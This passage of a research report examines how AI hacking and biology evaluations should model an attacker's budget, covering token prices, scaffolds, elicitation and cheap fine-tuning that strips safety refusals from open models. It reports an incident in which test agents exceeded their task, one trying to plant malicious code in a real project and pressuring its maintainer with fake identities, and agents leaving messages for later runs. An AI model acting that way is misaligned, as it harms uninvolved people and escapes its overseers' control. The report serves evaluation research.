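12 × ln(C/B) ÷ ln(r) months

before a success costs no more than the budget. At 13-fold a year, a success that costs ten times the budget comes within reach after 11 months. A search like Anthropic's of OpenBSD, at nearly $20,000 in April 2026, would cost about $1,000 by the middle of 2027 and so be within the amateur's means.

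Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest soon after models first reach that level, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

| Pace of price fall | Success costs 10 times the budget | Success costs 100 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold a year (when a performance level is new) | 6 months | 13 months |
| 13-fold a year (average) | 11 months | 22 months |
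| 4.7-fold a year (two years later) | 18 months | 36 months |

The 75-fold pace doesn't last, so the wait for a success that costs 100 times the budget would be longer than 13 months, even for a new ability.

Epoch AI's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, so the rate of price decline may not carry over to hacking. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the rate on data since 2023, and only rougher evidence extends it back to 2021. Estimates that count failed attempts also differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research on "cost-of-pass", a measure similar to cost per success, which fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

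The limited evidence from hacking is consistent with a fast decline in prices. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks four months after Opus 4.6 came out, at about 40% of the cost, close to the 43% expected if prices fell 13-fold a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 after five months at about a forty-fifth of the cost, a far steeper drop. Both comparisons use tasks that the models always solved, so they don't measure the price of harder ones. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens in a successful smart-contract exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. They estimate that an attacker could get 3.4 times as many exploits for the same computing budget as six months earlier, not counting any change in token prices.

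The price of a success can also fall when a new model succeeds more often. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, that model succeeded 181 times. If the two models had made the same number of attempts at the same price per attempt, the cost per success would have fallen about ninetyfold in roughly two months.

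A commenter on Roodman and Bye's post objected that finished work also requires retries, supporting software and a person to check the result, and expected these costs to fall much more slowly. The objection is strong for written advice about biology, which an expert must check. It is weaker for the hacking tasks above, because running an exploit shows whether it works.

Falling prices affect token caps too. AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens is worth about $2 at Opus 4.6's price and about three cents at DeepSeek V4-Pro's. A tester who keeps the same cap as prices fall simulates a poorer attacker each year, even though the real attacker's budget hasn't shrunk. Irregular suggests repeating tests regularly, or publishing token counts beside the dollar costs so that readers can adjust for price changes themselves. Finding out whether a newer model needs fewer tokens still requires a new test.

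## Scaffolds, prompts and the skill they require

Anyone with money can buy more tokens and attempts, but improving a scaffold takes someone who understands how the model fails and what the task needs. Scaffold improvement therefore stands mainly for an attacker's skill and staff time. That changes once someone publishes a good scaffold, because a novice can then download it.

### What a scaffold adds

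The simplest scaffold is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares a loop of this kind, ReAct, with three other scaffolds:

- Triframe, which METR developed, uses several copies of the model for every step. One copy suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and others again rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action.
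- Codex, from OpenAI, is a plain loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files.
- Claude Code, from Anthropic, is a loop that can start extra copies of the model to search through code or plan the next steps.

Codex and Claude Code also give the model much longer instructions, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. A scaffold manages the model's memory too, for example by summarising earlier turns.

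Choosing tools can take specialist knowledge. In its early hacking tests, AISI (2024) gave models a command line, a Python interpreter and a way to edit files. For harder puzzles it switched to a custom scaffold with the dedicated software that human contestants use. Building that scaffold required knowing which programs to include and making them work with a language model.

According to AISI, attackers differ in three ways that affect how much they can get out of a model: technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, knowledge of the subject (which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers), and access to computing for demanding methods such as running several cooperating copies of the model. An attacker can rent computing by the hour. The other two are forms of skill, and testers supply both, perhaps without noticing.

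### Five ways to spend $36

An attacker can also use the model itself to improve the scaffold. Wei and colleagues allowed this in the Princeton-led experiment that raised an agent's success rate from 58% to over 80%. They assumed an attacker with eight hours of chip time, costing less than $36, and no help from human experts or a stronger model.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model anyone can download. It has 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading models. They ran it in a public scaffold for hacking puzzles, and their only change to it was to remove the tool that let the model give up. An attempt normally ended after 20 turns.

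The puzzles came from InterCode, a collection of 100 from a high-school competition. The researchers discarded ten that no longer worked or that required the model to look at images. They set aside 54 for practice and tested the agent on the other 36, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group. The eight hours had to cover all 36 test puzzles, so the budget was less than a dollar per puzzle.

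The researchers compared five ways of using the computing power. The last column gives the average number of test puzzles still unsolved, from their failure analysis.

| Method | What happens | What eight hours allow | Unsolved puzzles out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repetition | The agent starts again from the same state | Up to 33 attempts | 15.1 after one attempt, 7.0 after ten |
| Rewriting the prompt | After each failure, the model adds advice to its own instructions | Up to 15 attempts | 16.2 after one attempt, 6.7 after ten |
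| Longer attempts | The agent gets more turns | No gain beyond 40 turns, which took 2.5 hours | 16.2 with 20 turns, 15.1 with 30 |
| Self-training | The researchers train the model on its own successful practice runs | One round, at 7.1 hours | 16.2 before, 16.8 after |
| Rewriting the scaffold | The model writes new versions of the loop that runs it, and practice puzzles decide which is best | Two or three versions | 16.2 before, 13.2 after two rounds |

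The starting figure is 15.1 in one row and 16.2 in the others, apparently because the two figures come from different sets of runs. A difference of one puzzle in this table may therefore mean nothing.

Wei and colleagues rank rewriting the prompt as the most dangerous of the five. Plain repetition gives the model the same information each time, so it can make the same mistake again, while a rewritten prompt includes a lesson from the last failure. But rewriting left only slightly fewer puzzles unsolved. The gap was largest after five attempts, when rewriting left 8.0 puzzles unsolved and repetition left 8.9. After ten attempts, the gap was a third of a puzzle.

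The researchers also credit rewriting with teaching the model to produce output the scaffold could read, since failures of that type fell from 2.9 puzzles to 0.2 over ten attempts. But they fell from 2.4 to 0.1 with plain repetition, so trying again seems to have been enough. A stronger model might diagnose its own failures better. On this evidence, testers who report pass@k from plain repetition underestimate the attacker a little, and those who report one attempt underestimate the attacker a lot.

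Both methods need a target that the attacker can reset. An attacker with a single attempt can use only the other three, which helped much less. Longer attempts stopped helping because the model got stuck. In one example, it began repeating the same message on the fifth turn and continued until the 60-turn limit.

The evidence for self-training is mixed. The researchers trained the model on only 33 successful runs, and report that five passes over this data improved its success rate on the test puzzles at every number of attempts. But they also counted slightly more unsolved puzzles after training than before, so any gain must have been small. Ten passes doubled the number of cases where the model got stuck repeating itself.

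Rewriting the scaffold worked best for a single attempt, raising the share of puzzles solved from 55% to 63%. Nearly all the gain came from eliminating avoidable failures, such as unreadable output and wrong guesses at the flag. Nine rounds produced no better result than two. The researchers describe the search as noisy, because each version's score on the practice puzzles was the only guide to what had worked.

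A single-attempt attacker thus solved about three more puzzles out of 36, compared with more than nine for an attacker who could retry. But an attacker can develop an improved scaffold once and use it on every later target, whereas retries take more resources for each target. With thousands of targets, improving the scaffold could become the better use of resources.

The experiment covered only easy puzzles. On two harder collections, the same agent solved an average of 2.6 of 40 puzzles and 6.5 of 200 in a single attempt of 20 turns, and ten more turns made almost no difference. On the larger collection, raising the limit from 10 turns to 30 reduced the number of puzzles where the agent ran out of turns from 131 to 73, but failures caused by unreadable output rose from 14 to 61. The extra tokens mostly exposed a weakness in how the model and scaffold worked together, which a larger token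 budget could not fix.

The hypothetical attacker needed no knowledge of hacking, but the researchers used considerable skill to write the software that ran these improvement loops, divide the puzzles and choose the training settings. They have since published their code, so an attacker now needs only enough skill to run it. Wei and colleagues add that a real attacker could do more than they did, for instance by letting the model search the web or reading the failed runs and correcting the prompt by hand.

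### What elicitation is worth

AISI's statement that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times more training compute very probably goes back to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, works as follows:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C, and add a technique such as a better prompt or a new tool.
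2. Measure the model's improved score on a benchmark.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model without the technique would need to reach that score.

The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

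| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Increase in the cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | None |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
| An agent scaffold that lets the model learn from its mistakes | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |
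| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

Most of these figures are lower bounds. Davidson and colleagues say that most techniques are worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. AISI restates this as a range, "between five and twenty". A clever scaffold can also be expensive to run. If an ordinary attempt cost $10, a scaffold that multiplied the cost by 80 would raise it to $800, which is most of the budget of RAND's amateur.

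The figures are a poor guide to what a tester could add to a model in 2026. Davidson and colleagues took the numbers from other papers and ran no experiments, so they have little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies to one kind of task, while more training compute improves a model at almost everything. Many of the examples used models much weaker than GPT-4. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before releasing them, so current models already have much of this benefit when a tester starts work.

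An experiment by METR (2024) fits that explanation. METR built agents on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, gave them a mixture of moderately easy tasks and measured the gains from further work on the agents. PulseAugur, a site that summarises AI research, reports that OpenAI's own additional training raised the agents' success by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that METR's changes to prompts and tools produced a smaller gain, which could not be distinguished from chance. This suggests that a modest effort by outsiders may not add much once a competent developer has finished training a model. METR's effort was itself modest, though, so its failure to find improvements in 2024 is weak evidence of what a determined group could find.

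### Do newer models need less scaffolding?

METR's 2026 comparison offers some evidence that they do. Some people had doubted METR's measurements of time horizons because METR used its own general-purpose scaffolds, while Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into Claude Code and Codex and optimised them for their own models. METR therefore compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe.

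The commercial scaffolds did no better. To judge how much of the difference was chance, METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million. When METR suspected that Claude Code might need more, it raised Opus 4.5's budget to 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR's earlier trials of the commercial scaffolds, which began with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in April 2025, had not shown major improvements either.

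If METR's scaffolds and Claude Code perform equally well, anyone who pays for Claude Code has a scaffold about as good as a specialist evaluator's. Claude Code's success on RAND's hacking puzzles with plain prompts is similar evidence. In both cases, Anthropic's engineers supplied the skill an attacker once needed, which matters a great deal when a tester is standing in for a novice.

METR's result may not apply to hacking, which may depend more on specialised tools than the software and research tasks METR used. METR also let Claude Code and Codex work alone, while people normally correct them along the way. All four scaffolds it compared were well built, so the result doesn't mean that a model could manage with a bad one. Even the choice between good ones may matter, since METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. A tester who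 runs every model in the same scaffold may therefore underestimate some of them.

METR also found failures that had more to do with the scaffold than with the model's ability. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once judged its solution to be poor at the last step of a four-step plan and submitted it anyway. In a task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 wrote a script that used most of them without printing the answers. Such a mistake would do an attacker little harm against a copied program but could ruin the only attempt at a live target.

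A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* suggests that extra elicitation may have lost some of its value because developers now use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This already brings out the abilities that are easy to reach, so the commenter thinks the gap between what models can do and what they normally show has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. The argument is strongest for tasks like those used in training, at about the same token budget. The commenter accepts that a model's abilities could still be partly hidden on messier tasks with goals that are hard to check.

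Careful prompting by an expert may therefore still add more in biology and chemistry than in hacking. This is an inference from the comment's argument, and the comment includes no measurements.

### METR's guidelines for moderate effort

Even if scaffolds matter less than they did, a tester still has to decide when to stop improving one. In March 2024, METR published guidelines for this, which are meant to help testers estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of elicitation without doing all of that work.

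The tester divides the tasks into a development set, for improving the agent, and a test set, for the final score. After giving the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best available scaffold, the tester reads through the failures and sorts them into three types:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, format its answer wrongly or wait for a person to confirm the next step, or a bug may cut off its instructions.
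- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea, for example, or lose track of its goal.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on one task but may do harm on another. An agent that checks every step carefully may avoid mistakes on short tasks and run out of tokens on long ones.

The tester must correct every spurious failure, including those in the final test. For real failures, the tester should make a serious attempt to improve the agent on the development set, but any that remain in the final test count as failures. For failures that involve trade-offs, the tester can either correct them all or improve the agent on the development set and accept those that remain. The tester can stop after dealing with all the spurious failures and every other major type, or only the five most important other types if new ones keep appearing.

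METR lets testers count a spurious failure as a success instead of fixing it, which saves staff time but can inflate the score. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of 20 attempts, and seven of the 14 failures are spurious. The raw score is 30%. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives 65%. If the tester fixes them and reruns those seven attempts, and they succeed as often as the other 13 did, the score will be about 46%.

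The three types correspond roughly to different attackers. Part of METR's definition of a spurious failure in the model's behaviour is that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. An amateur attacker could remove most of these failures, so a test that leaves them in place underestimates what nearly any attacker could do with the model. Getting past a real failure may take months of specialist work, which perhaps only a criminal group or a state would invest.

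Trade-offs are easy to overlook when classifying an agent's failures. A tester wants an agent that does well across a whole set of tasks, while an attacker may care about a single target. If the agent's browsing tool misreads one website's unusual layout, the tester may reasonably decline to write special software for that site, but an attacker who wants to get into it would write the software. Testers who count trade-offs as real failures are therefore modelling an attacker who will accept any target.

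METR asks testers to check their work in several ways. They should read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain why. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that they have tailored the agent to the development tasks. They can also see whether their elicitation procedure brings out an ability in a password-locked model, one that researchers have trained to hide the ability unless the prompt contains a certain password. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically and don't expect another team to raise it much.

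METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these three groups. But nearly two years later, GPT-5's conversations with an absent user matched one of the spurious failures on METR's list, which suggests the category is useful and still applies to better models.

### Staff time as a measure of effort

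Skill is much harder to count than tokens. Davidson and colleagues left human labour out of their costs, and Wei and colleagues counted only the cost of chip time. A tester therefore cannot learn from either study how many hours of expert work an attacker would need to get the same results.

METR's guidelines come with an example protocol, designed for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month for the whole evaluation. That is more money but less time than RAND allows a criminal syndicate (OC3). METR's testers would probably match the syndicate on any problem that more computing can solve, but they might miss improvements that come from months of watching a model fail. The protocol deals with AI systems that could cause harm largely on their own, including after someone has stolen the model, so METR did not design it to match a criminal syndicate.

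Under METR's protocol, the token budget for a task should also cost at least twice as much as paying a person to do the work. If a task takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour, the budget should be at least $1,600, enough for about 160 of AISI's runs under its 50-million-token cap. METR's rule is much more generous than common practice, at least for long tasks.

Hours worked are an imperfect measure of the skill and effort that go into a scaffold. An hour from someone who has built ten hacking agents accomplishes more than an hour from a beginner, and a team that adapts an old scaffold in two days also relies on the months it spent building the original. Reporting only the two days would make the result look easier to reproduce than it is.

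METR's own test, which does not count hours, is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance. METR suggests checking this afterwards by having another team try. If the second team raises the score sharply within a week, the first team's effort was too small to represent any attacker with a week to spare. If the second team fails, that is modest evidence that the score was close to what moderate effort can reach, though both teams may share the same blind spots.

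An open competition can bring in people with different skills, including some whom a government institute would never think to hire. AISI launched a bounty asking outsiders for new tests and agent scaffolds to help assess dangerous capabilities. The range of entries could show how much results depend on individual skill. If most entrants did as well as the winner, a novice might too. If one entry far outperformed the others, the score would reflect a rare expert's skill. Publishing the winning scaffold, however, would let anyone benefit from that skill.

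### When testers have fewer tools than attackers

Testers can't use every tool an attacker has, however much staff time they spend, because some tools are unsafe to use in a test. For its simulated networks, AISI used to give agents open access to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one in 122 runs on seven models.

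In ten of those runs, an agent took harmful actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm in its investigation, and its staff stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem.

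The agents had been trying to solve the task, but in some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to believe that it had no solution within the rules. METR would class this as a spurious failure. But AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

One agent also left messages on a public website for others working on the same challenge, offering accounts and files that later agents found and used. When agents can help each other across runs, the runs are no longer independent, so the standard formula for pass@k would not apply. This sharing would help an attacker, but it makes the success rate hard for a tester to interpret.

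AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests, then announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it could resume most of its testing, with tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests and a review of test design. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default on simulated networks.

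The restriction removes things an attacker would have. AISI noted in April 2026 that many of its tests need outside services, because agents read documentation, use collections of code and rely on other companies' tools. Without them, a model has only what it remembers and what the tester has installed. It also can't try to deceive real people, as Mythos 5 did. An attacker could let an agent attempt that, but no responsible tester could measure how often it works on people who haven't agreed to take part.

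Testers can install tools and copies of documentation in advance to replace some of what the agents lose. Choosing them takes expertise, and the choice can reveal the answer. If the tester installs the one program that a puzzle requires, the model no longer has to work out which one to use, and the test may overstate what a novice could do without the tester's knowledge. A large collection of tools reveals less but takes longer to prepare.

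The restriction on internet access matters more when a model fails than when it succeeds. Both Astra models broke into Zero Energy without internet access, and having it could only have made their attacks cheaper or faster. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but an attacker could have let it download tools and look up documentation that AISI's test did not provide.

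## Fine-tuning effort and access to the model's weights

Fine-tuning, unlike longer runs or better scaffolds, changes the model itself, and most attackers have no way to fine-tune the leading models. A tester who fine-tunes a model before testing it therefore assumes an attacker who has the access to do the same, as well as money and skill.

### Three routes to fine-tuning

The simplest way to fine-tune a model is to download one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone with the weights can choose the training data, the goal and the amount of training.

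Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends in examples, the company trains a private copy of the model, and the customer uses it without receiving the weights. The company can inspect the examples, refuse the job or close the account. But in *Illusory Safety* (2025), researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI found that customers could still undo the safety training of the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for tuning. Those weren't always the companies' strongest models overall, since the one from Anthropic was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of its family.

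The remaining way to get a model's weights is to steal them. A thief can fine-tune a stolen model as freely as someone who downloads an open one, and the stolen model may be much more capable to begin with.

An ordinary subscriber who can't fine-tune a model may still get past its refusals with a jailbreak. For that reason, when Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared the open model gpt-oss with the closed model o3 in biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. They treated it as an upper bound on what a subscriber could get by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

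### Removing refusals costs little

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals or teach it to do something new. Removing refusals takes much less effort because the model already has the knowledge. Many attackers don't need to do it themselves, since other people publish modified copies of open models. CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US Military Academy, reported in July 2026 that it had tried some of these copies and found almost no guardrails left.

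Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much ability refusals conceal. They tested two families of open models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, and multiplied two rates for each model:

effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of harmful requests answered

The knowledge questions come from a public multiple-choice test. They cover subjects related to weapons but are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The harmful requests are open-ended, and another AI model judged whether each response complied. The safety gap is the difference in the product before and after the researchers removed the safeguards.

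The table gives the biology results for one of their methods, further training on 51 examples. The knowledge scores were measured before this training, which hardly changed them except in the smallest Qwen model, whose score fell by six points. The gaps are calculated from the rounded rates.

| Model (parameters) | Knowledge questions right | Harmful requests answered before | Harmful requests answered after | Safety gap (points) |
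|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 32 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 45 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 53 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 49 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 65 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 51% | 74% | 51% | −15 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 75% | 79% | 3 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 75% | 43% | 98% | 41 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 81% | 20% | 95% | 62 |
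| Qwen, 72 billion | 84% | 21% | 92% | 60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between effective capability with safeguards on and after the training widens as models grow. This is broadly right, though the gap dips at Llama's 70-billion model, which answered 18% of the harmful requests before the training. Larger models have more knowledge, and in the Qwen family they also refuse more at the start, so an attacker has more to uncover. The effective capability of the 3-billion and 405-billion Llama models rises from 2% and 3% with safeguards on to 47% and 68% after the training.

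The measure is crude. A model with no knowledge would still score 25% if it answered every request, because each knowledge question has four options. The researchers add that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place.

The training was cheap. None of these runs took more than 24 training steps, and all of them fitted on a single machine with eight H100 chips, although the largest Llama needed a separate set-up. In the Princeton-led experiment on improving hacking agents, each chip cost at most $4.50 an hour. At that price the machine rents for $36 an hour, so RAND's amateur, with $1,000, could use it for more than a day. Another published technique needs no training and did less damage to the model's answers to ordinary questions.

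People can also remove safeguards by accident. After training on 50 harmless examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 74% of the harmful biology requests, up from none. A company that adapts a model for its own purposes and publishes the result could give attackers a copy without safeguards.

A model's size is a modest barrier to fine-tuning it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.56 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker would need 20 of them to hold the weights, and more to train the model. Renting three eight-chip machines would cost $108 an hour. That would use up the amateur's budget in about nine hours, but a professional working alone could afford several days.

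Developers have looked for ways to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why these defences weaken as training continues. It assumes an attacker who has the weights, controls all of the training, including its length, and wants a model that complies with harmful requests and remains useful. A defence can therefore work either by preventing compliance or by making a compliant model useless. Training length is part of the attacker's budget, so showing that a defence holds for 100 steps does not show that it holds for 1,000.

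### OpenAI's seven-figure attacker

Teaching a model new skills takes specialised data, expertise and far more computing. The clearest public statement of how much an attacker might spend on this comes from OpenAI's study of fine-tuning gpt-oss. The study estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per hacking puzzle.

Wallace and colleagues describe an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect data on harmful subjects, and has a large computing budget, "e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours". This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing model much further.

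At $4.50 an hour, $1 million buys about 220,000 chip-hours, or nine days on 1,000 chips. RAND puts a criminal syndicate's budget for an entire operation at up to $1 million, so someone who spends several million on computing alone belongs with the state-sponsored groups at OC4. Training the larger gpt-oss model, the one in this study, took 2.1 million H100-hours according to OpenAI's model card, or about $9.5 million at the same price. The top of the attacker's budget would therefore roughly cover the computing for the original training run. This attacker mainly lacks the expertise and data to use that computing well, and the money for experiments that fail.

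The seven-figure budget describes the attacker, not the cost of OpenAI's own runs. The testers were probably more skilled than that attacker, because they used the company's best internal methods and the same training software it uses for its own reasoning models. The researchers also note that building some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice would have.

### Large gains in biology, small ones in hacking

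In biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, search the web more effectively, and answer questions from public and internal datasets. Scores rose substantially on many of the tests. The largest increase was on a set of long written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero on these because it refused to answer, but after training it scored above human experts.

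Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to web browsing. Attackers with far less than $1 million could do both. Removing refusals costs almost nothing, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to use a browser before release, though an attacker would have to supply the search tool. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much of the gain someone with $1,000 could have obtained, but it may well be most of it.

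The more expensive part of the training accomplished less. Even after training on data made for the purpose, the model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

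OpenAI had also halved the biology data in some of the datasets used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were similar to those of o4-mini, which was trained without this reduction. Halving the data was therefore a weak safeguard. The researchers also took the result as a sign that an attacker who restored the data might not gain much quickly.

For hacking, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles and tested it on professional-level ones it hadn't seen. Its score rose by too little to rule out chance and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model they tested failed every attempt without hints. Training gpt-oss to imitate successful runs by a stronger model improved its results by at most four percentage points.

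Removing refusals and training with a browser, the two changes that helped most in biology, did little for hacking. The released gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing gave it useful information in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with hacking skill. The model waited too long on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, and further training on a few hundred hacking puzzles added little.

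An attacker in 2025 would therefore have gained little by paying to train a model on hacking tasks. Newer models make fewer of these general mistakes, so specialised training might now help more, but the gpt-oss study can't show whether it does.

### What the study left out

The researchers list several reasons why a determined attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic, with a browser or a command line and no system for dividing work among several copies of the model. They didn't train the model on a large body of additional text, which might help where harm depends more on knowledge than on reasoning.

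Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 were tested as released, with jailbreaks where they refused, so the comparison underestimates what an attacker could get from them. Wallace and colleagues point out that if an untuned rival still beats the fine-tuned gpt-oss, the rival really is stronger. But the lack of tuning weakens any claim that gpt-oss adds danger, because a rival that scored slightly below it might have overtaken it with the same training, in which case attackers already had something better.

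The study mainly examines how much one more release would add to the risk from models that people can already download. The researchers warn that this isn't enough, because if every developer compares its model only with the last open release, each increase in risk can look small while the total reaches a dangerous level.

Specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences, need a separate assessment from language models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune on public biological data, or extract information from inside the model that its ordinary output doesn't reveal. A developer who tests only the released version would miss both. Because the data is public, this attacker doesn't have to collect it, which was a large part of the work for OpenAI's attacker.

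### Tests of the open models of 2026

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model between those dates. They judged it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model, but well behind the leading closed ones (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

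| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| ExploitBench flaws on which the model got its own code to run | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

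The two institutes report no fine-tuning, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of their usual tests. Fine-tuning to remove refusals would probably have changed little, because Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks. The omission does matter for training the model to hack, because the assessment has no evidence on what an attacker could gain from it.

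AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models has the same limitation. The testers got around DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again. AISI says it made no special effort to bring out the models' full ability, and thinks its results are therefore slightly too low. It estimates that these open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If fine-tuning improved the open models even modestly, the real lag would be shorter and defenders would have less time to prepare.

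Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and practice tasks but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

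An attacker could try to restore the missing skill. The effort required depends on how much hacking relies on general ability, and the gpt-oss failures suggest that it relies on it heavily. Kimi K3.1 Pro has strong general ability. In the announcement of its own open model, Ergo, Amazon (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% on a software benchmark where GPT-6 Astra scored 71.2%. The natural test of Moonshot's approach would be to train the model on hacking tasks under a stated budget and measure how quickly the skill returns.

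Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence with three weeks of extra training before releasing the weights. Mistral says the release advances the frontier of open models in cybersecurity. Some of the model's defensive skill probably carries over to attack, since attackers also need to find flaws. The result also shows that further training can add skill in weeks when a developer has the right data and staff, even though the gain on gpt-oss was small. An attacker would have neither Mistral's staff nor its data, but would start from the improved model.

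None of these releases has a readily available figure like OpenAI's for how much a simulated attacker could spend on fine-tuning. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a reassuring score would still hold after $1,000 of further training, let alone $1 million.

### Fine-tuning thresholds in law

California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the legislature passed in 2024, used computing and cost thresholds to determine when a fine-tuned model stopped being the original developer's responsibility. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would take on a developer's duties only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

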